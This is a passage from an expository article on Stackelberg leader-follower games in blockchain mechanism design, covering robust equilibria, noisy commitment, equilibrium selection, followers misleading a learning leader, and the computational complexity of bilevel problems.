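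Hajjar concludes that realistic protocol fees are far too low for a copy to succeed, but the calculation uses 99.7 percent for the trading fee instead of 0.3 percent. With the correct figure, the paper's typical protocol fee, 0.06 percent of each trade, is exactly at the threshold for a copy to succeed.

The providers can lower that limit by depositing their coins through a contract that Hajjar calls the Grim Forker. If the protocol fee rises above a chosen threshold and the contract holds more than half of the exchange's coins, the contract moves its coins to a copy of the exchange without the fee and locks them there for a time. The copy is then the larger exchange, so traders follow. A governing group that cares about future income therefore keeps the fee at the threshold. As long as it does, the providers lose nothing by joining.

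A group that wanted quick income might raise the fee anyway. Hajjar also assumes the providers own none of the tokens that entitle holders to the protocol fee. A provider with many of these tokens could lose more from a lower fee than it gained. The contract also has no power until it holds more than half of the coins.

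## General results on when the leader's plan fails

A plan can fail because the leader later wants to change it, because block producers manipulate the rule, or because followers commit first. It can also fail when everyone keeps to the game as the leader described it, because the leader's calculation assumes that followers never make small mistakes, that they see exactly what the leader did, and that their past behaviour shows what they want. Game theorists have worked out what happens when one of these assumptions is slightly wrong.

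### Ties

Suppose a seller sets a price for one buyer, who values the good at 5. At a price of 5, the buyer is indifferent between buying and leaving. The optimistic convention assumes that an indifferent follower does what the leader prefers, and the pessimistic convention assumes the opposite:

Optimistic: max over x of max over y ∈ BR(x) of L(x, y)

Pessimistic: max over x of min over y ∈ BR(x) of L(x, y)

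Researchers call the optimistic solution a strong Stackelberg equilibrium and the pessimistic one a weak Stackelberg equilibrium. Under the optimistic convention, the seller charges 5 and earns 5. Under the pessimistic convention, a price of 5 earns nothing and a price of 4.99 earns 4.99. The seller can always earn slightly more by moving the price closer to 5, so there is no best price and no equilibrium.

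The usual defence of the optimistic convention is that the leader can break the tie by giving up almost nothing, as the seller does by charging 4.99. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) shows that the possible equilibrium payoffs of a leader who can randomize form an interval. In generic games, which have no exact coincidences among the payoffs, this interval is a single number, so the convention does not affect what the leader can earn.

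But the convention doesn't account for errors in the seller's estimate of the buyer's value. If the seller expects a value of 5 and the true value is 4.9, a price of 5 earns 0, while a price of 4.8 earns 4.8 whether the value is 4.9 or 5. A seller who knows only that the value is equally likely to be anywhere between 4.8 and 5.2 does best to charge 4.8. A price of 5 would sell only half the time and earn 2.5 on average.

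The loss is abrupt because there is only one buyer. With a thousand buyers whose values differ, a price that is slightly too high loses only the buyers whose values are just below it. The optimal storage scheme lacked this protection because its taxes left all high-value users at nearly the same point of indifference.

### Followers who are almost rational

Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, study a leader who allows for small mistakes. They assume that the follower may choose any action whose payoff is less than δ below the best available, and that the leader prepares for the worst of these actions:

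BR_δ(x) = all y with F(x, y) > (the follower's highest payoff given x) − δ

The leader chooses x to maximize the minimum of L(x, y) over BR_δ(x)

The reason for the mistake doesn't matter. The follower may have miscalculated, or the leader may have estimated the follower's payoffs slightly wrong.

Conitzer's small game shows the effect. The leader chooses Up or Down, and the follower chooses Left or Right. If the follower picks Left, the leader gets 1 from Up and 0 from Down. If the follower picks Right, the leader gets 3 from Up and 2 from Down. The follower gets 1 for answering Up with Left or Down with Right, and 0 otherwise. If the leader commits to playing Down with probability d, the follower expects 2d − 1 more from Right than from Left, and the leader expects 3 − d when the follower picks Right.

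Under the optimistic convention, the leader sets d at 1/2 and earns 2.5. The follower is then indifferent, and if it switched to Left, the leader would earn only 0.5. A leader who expects mistakes of up to δ can prevent this by choosing Down a little more often.

| Possible mistake δ | Chance of Down | Payoff the leader can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0, with ties in the leader's favour | 0.50 | 2.50 |
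| 0.1 | 0.55 | 2.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| More than 1 | 0 | 1 |

Gan and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let Δ be the largest margin by which the leader can make whichever follower action it chooses better for the follower than all the others. If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and δ is smaller than Δ, the leader can guarantee at least its optimistic payoff minus δ/Δ.

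The leader follows its original plan with probability 1 − δ/Δ and otherwise uses the commitment that makes the desired response better by Δ. On average, that response is then better than every other by at least δ, so the follower still chooses it.

In Conitzer's game, Δ is 1 and the leader's payoffs range up to 3, so the theorem limits the loss to 3δ. The actual loss is δ/2. Once δ exceeds Δ, the theorem no longer applies, and the leader's guaranteed payoff drops suddenly from 2 to 1.

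The leader has to plan for followers' mistakes. Gan and colleagues construct a game in which the optimistic plan can leave the leader worse off than the robust plan by at least a quarter of the payoff range. A leader who prepares for every possible response, however foolish, can lose just as much.

The robust plan is also harder to compute. With one follower and payoffs listed in a table, a leader can find the optimistic plan by solving one linear program for each follower action, which computers can do quickly. Gan and colleagues' exact method for the robust plan checks sets of actions instead, and 20 actions form about a million sets. They prove that with n follower actions, finding a plan within 1/(2n) of the best guarantee is NP-hard. For a fixed margin of error, they give a method whose running time grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential.

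### Followers who don't see the leader's action clearly

Bagwell (1995) found in *Commitment and observability in games* that even a tiny chance that the follower misreads the leader's action can eliminate the advantage of moving first. In his example, each player chooses between S, the action a Stackelberg leader would take, and C, the action from the simultaneous game. Each payoff pair lists the leader's payoff first.

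| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader plays C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The follower wants to match the leader's action. If the follower sees that action perfectly, the leader plays S and gets 5 instead of the 4 it would get from C.

Now suppose the follower sees a signal that is right 99 percent of the time. If the follower is sure that the leader plays S, it treats a signal of C as an error and plays S anyway. The leader can then switch to C and get 6, so S cannot be part of an equilibrium without randomization. In the only such equilibrium, both play C, as in the simultaneous game. Bagwell's theorem holds for any amount of noise, however small, as long as every signal is possible after every action and the follower has a single best response to each action.

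Van Damme and Hurkens replied in 1997, in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, that the result depends on ignoring equilibria in which players randomize. Bagwell's game has one that is close to the Stackelberg outcome. If the signal is wrong with probability ε, then:

- The leader plays S with probability 1 − ε.
- The follower plays S after a signal of S. After a signal of C, it plays S with probability (1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε).

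Because the leader sometimes plays C, a signal of C is now equally likely to be true or false. The follower is willing to respond with C about half the time, which removes the leader's gain from switching. The leader earns 4.99 with an error rate of 1 percent, almost as much as with perfect observation, and 4.88 with an error rate of 10 percent. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, calculates that this equilibrium exists as long as the signal is right at least three quarters of the time.

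There is also a third equilibrium, in which the leader rarely plays S, so theory alone doesn't settle which outcome to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens support theirs with a method for choosing among equilibria. In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) tested which outcome occurs among student players, using payoffs with the same strategic structure as Bagwell's. In each version of the experiment, 20 leaders played five rounds against changing partners.

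| Chance of a wrong signal | Leaders playing S, round 1 | Leaders playing S, round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1 percent | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10 percent | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

In the versions with noise, followers who saw a signal of S answered with C only 16 times out of 212. They mostly believed the signal, and leaders learned that playing S was worthwhile. For experienced players in a game with two actions, this is good evidence against Bagwell's prediction. Huck and Müller suggest that with many possible quantities, behaviour might settle between the two outcomes.

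*Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) proves that in generic games with several leaders and followers, at least one subgame perfect outcome survives when followers observe the leaders' moves with a small amount of noise. The surviving outcome need not be the one the leaders planned for.

Anyone can read the code that sets a public blockchain's rules, so noise in observing the rules is a smaller concern than the effort of reading them. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that even a small cost of observing the leader can make commitment worthless. In von Stackelberg's duopoly, whether firm 2 looks always, sometimes or never, a single quantity maximizes firm 1's expected profit, so firm 1 doesn't randomize. Firm 2 can work out that quantity and has no reason to pay to see it. Firm 1 then can't influence firm 2's output, and both firms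 make 4 units.

Randomizing doesn't restore the value of commitment here, because firm 1 is never indifferent between two quantities. Commitment does regain its value if players are only approximately rational, choosing better options more often than worse ones, but not always. Imperfect reasoning also helped the leader in the experiment.

### Several equilibria among the followers

When there are several followers, the leader may be unable to predict its payoff from an action, even if everyone is rational and sees everything. Suppose two operators are deciding whether to upgrade to new software. Each gets 2 if both upgrade, 0 if it upgrades alone, and 1 if it keeps the old software. The designer values a joint upgrade at 10 and offers a subsidy of s to each operator that upgrades.

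If the subsidy s is below 1, there are two equilibria without randomization: both operators upgrade, or neither does. With no subsidy, the designer gets 10 in the first and 0 in the second, so its payoff depends on which equilibrium occurs. An optimistic designer pays nothing and expects 10. A pessimistic designer pays each operator slightly more than 1, so that each does better by upgrading whatever the other does, and gets almost 8.

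*Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) points out that a single indifferent follower loses nothing by choosing what the leader prefers. This is the usual defence of assuming that followers break ties in the leader's favour, but it doesn't apply to the upgrade game, because neither operator is indifferent once it knows what the other will do. If both are using the old software, an operator who upgrades alone to please the designer loses 1.

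The designer can do better than either plan by offering a subsidy of 1.1 only to an operator that upgrades alone. Upgrading is then always the better choice, so both operators upgrade and the designer pays nothing.

*Induced Stackelberg Equilibrium Seeking via Iterative Tikhonov Regularization* (Cianchi, Sanjab and Grammatico, 2026) develops a more general method that also uses an incentive whose cost shrinks to zero. The leader chooses a selection function φ that measures how undesirable each outcome is, and adds β times φ to every follower's cost. For any positive β, the followers have only one equilibrium. As β shrinks to zero, that equilibrium approaches the equilibrium of the original game with the lowest φ.

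For example, suppose that two operators supply x₁ and x₂ units of capacity, and that each has a cost of

(x₁ + x₂ − y)²/2

where y is the total the designer asks for. Any split that adds up to y is an equilibrium. A designer who wants an even split can use φ = x₁² + x₂². Each operator then supplies

y/(2 + 2β)

If y is 10, this is 4.55 units when β is 0.1 and 4.95 when β is 0.01. In the limit as β goes to 0, each operator supplies 5 units and the incentive is zero.

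The leader doesn't need to know the followers' costs. In each round, it observes how they respond to its current decision and to a slightly different one, adjusts its decision accordingly and lowers β. Cianchi and colleagues' printed formula subtracts the two results in the wrong order, which would move the leader away from better decisions, but their proof works once the order is reversed. It shows that the leader approaches a point where small changes no longer help, which may not be the best overall. In their simulation, a manager sets hourly prices for households and firms that trade electricity, and the manager's costs fall and then level off.

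The method requires the followers' game to be monotone, a condition under which any average of two equilibria is also an equilibrium. The capacity example is monotone, but the upgrade example isn't, because its equilibria are isolated. On a public blockchain, where accounts are free, an operator in the capacity example could also avoid part of the charge by splitting its supply between two accounts, which lowers the sum of squares.

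### Followers who mislead a leader that learns

Followers who know that a leader is learning from their behaviour may act against their short-run interest. For example, a bandwidth user may send less now to get a lower price later. Suppose a buyer values a good at 5, and a seller who doesn't know this tries a different price each day. Refusing an offer of 4 costs the buyer 1 that day. But if the buyer refuses every price above 1, the seller will settle on 1, and the buyer will gain 4 a day from then on. A buyer who honestly accepted any price up to 5 would soon face a price of 5 and gain nothing.

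*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) considers a leader that sees only the follower's responses and takes them at face value. A follower that can respond in any way it likes can lead this leader to any outcome that gives the leader at least its maximin payoff, which is the most the leader can guarantee itself whatever the follower does. The follower does this by pretending that it would respond to any other commitment in the way that is worst for the leader.

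The buyer might refuse every price, so the seller's maximin payoff is 0 and the buyer can induce any price. If another customer would always pay 3, the buyer couldn't push the price below 3. Birmpas and colleagues also show that a follower can quickly compute the false payoffs that serve it best, so the leader can't rely on good lies being hard to find.

In the seller's case the buyer only has to pretend until the price is fixed. Deception can also pay when the follower has to keep it up forever, as in the game from *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*. A leader and a follower contribute u and v to a task of size ζ, which only the follower knows. In one version their costs are:

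Leader: (ζ − u − v)² + 2u² + v²

Follower: (ζ − u − v)² + v²

If the leader knew the size ζ, it would do best to contribute a fifth of it. When it doesn't know ζ, it contributes a fifth of its estimate. The next table shows what happens when ζ is 1 and the leader infers it from the follower's contribution.

| Follower's behaviour | Leader's estimate | u | v | Leader's cost | Follower's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
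| Honest | 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.400 | 0.320 |
| Acts as if the task were 15 percent larger | 1.15 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.414 | 0.308 |

The exaggerating follower contributes 0.46, although 0.38 would be better for it in any single round, because contributing more makes the leader contribute more in later rounds. The leader loses about 0.014 in every round, and collecting more data doesn't help it, because the follower behaves exactly like one with a larger task.

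The paper's theorem covers any rule that the leader might use to turn noisy past observations into an estimate. Over T rounds, the leader's total loss in the worst case grows at least as fast as

max{log T, min{C, T}}

where C limits the follower's total squared deviation from its short-run best response. Without manipulation, the loss grows only like log T, so the average loss per round shrinks to zero. If C grows in proportion to T, so does the loss, and the leader never learns its way out. But the theorem fixes the form of the leader's incentive rule. A leader free to redesign that rule might be able to make exaggeration unprofitable.

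### How hard it is to compute the plan

Even a leader with perfect information may be unable to calculate its best action. Computer scientists classify such problems partly by how hard it is to check a proposed answer. A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class.

When all objectives and constraints in a two-level problem are linear, a computer can check a proposed plan by solving a linear program to confirm that the follower's response is a best response. The problem is therefore in NP. If the follower must choose whole numbers, or if a third level is added, this check can itself be NP-hard. These versions belong to a higher class, Σ₂ᵖ.

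| Problem | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| One follower, payoffs in a table, leader may randomize | Quick to solve |
| Two levels, linear | NP-complete |
| Two levels, linear, whole-number choices | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Two levels, leader sets prices, follower solves an NP-complete problem | Σ₂ᵖ-complete in more than 50 cases |
| Three levels, linear | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

Robert Jeroslow proved in 1985 that the linear two-level problem is NP-hard. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) shows that it is still NP-complete when the leader chooses only one number, such as a single fee. It also cites an earlier proof that the problem becomes easy when the followers make only a fixed number of choices. The difficulty therefore comes from the complexity of the followers' decisions, so a designer can't avoid it by using a simpler rule.

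Adding followers to the second level doesn't necessarily make the problem harder. *Are Single-Leader-Multi-Follower Problems Particular Cases of Bilevel Optimization?* (2026) shows how to turn a linear problem with several followers into one with a single follower, under the optimistic convention. According to the same paper, Jeroslow showed that the problem with three linear levels is at least as hard as any problem in Σ₂ᵖ, and Sugishita and Carvalho showed that it belongs to that class. *On the Computational Complexity of Bilevel Integer Linear Programming* (2026) establishes the same result for two levels with whole-number choices.

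The pricing result comes from *The Complexity of Stackelberg Pricing Games* (Grüne, Henke and colleagues, 2025). One of the follower problems it covers is the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits into a limited space. A block producer faces much the same problem when transactions differ in size. Producers may therefore settle for a good selection instead of the best one, which is another reason to plan for followers whose choices are only nearly optimal.

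All of these results concern the worst case, so they are compatible with the simple blockchain models that have exact formulas for their solutions.

The results also depend on conjectures. If P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems with quickly checkable answers are not quickly solvable, then neither NP-complete problems nor the Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems have polynomial-time solutions. Showing that the Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still requires a stronger conjecture, NP ≠ Σ₂ᵖ. *Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy for many natural Problems* (2023) explains that, under this conjecture, no one can rewrite them as reasonably small integer programs, the form that the best commercial solvers handle.

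None of these results relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes at least 2^(cn) steps on n variables for some positive constant c. OpenAI announced a refutation in October 2026, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave another, with an exponent that grows more slowly than n. The new algorithms are far from polynomial, so they leave open whether P ≠ NP and whether NP ≠ Σ₂ᵖ. Gan and colleagues mention a related hypothesis only in a footnote about approximating Nash equilibria, and their own hardness result assumes P ≠ NP.

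The refutation removes the support for more precise claims about running time that assumed the hypothesis, but it doesn't give designers a faster method in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.
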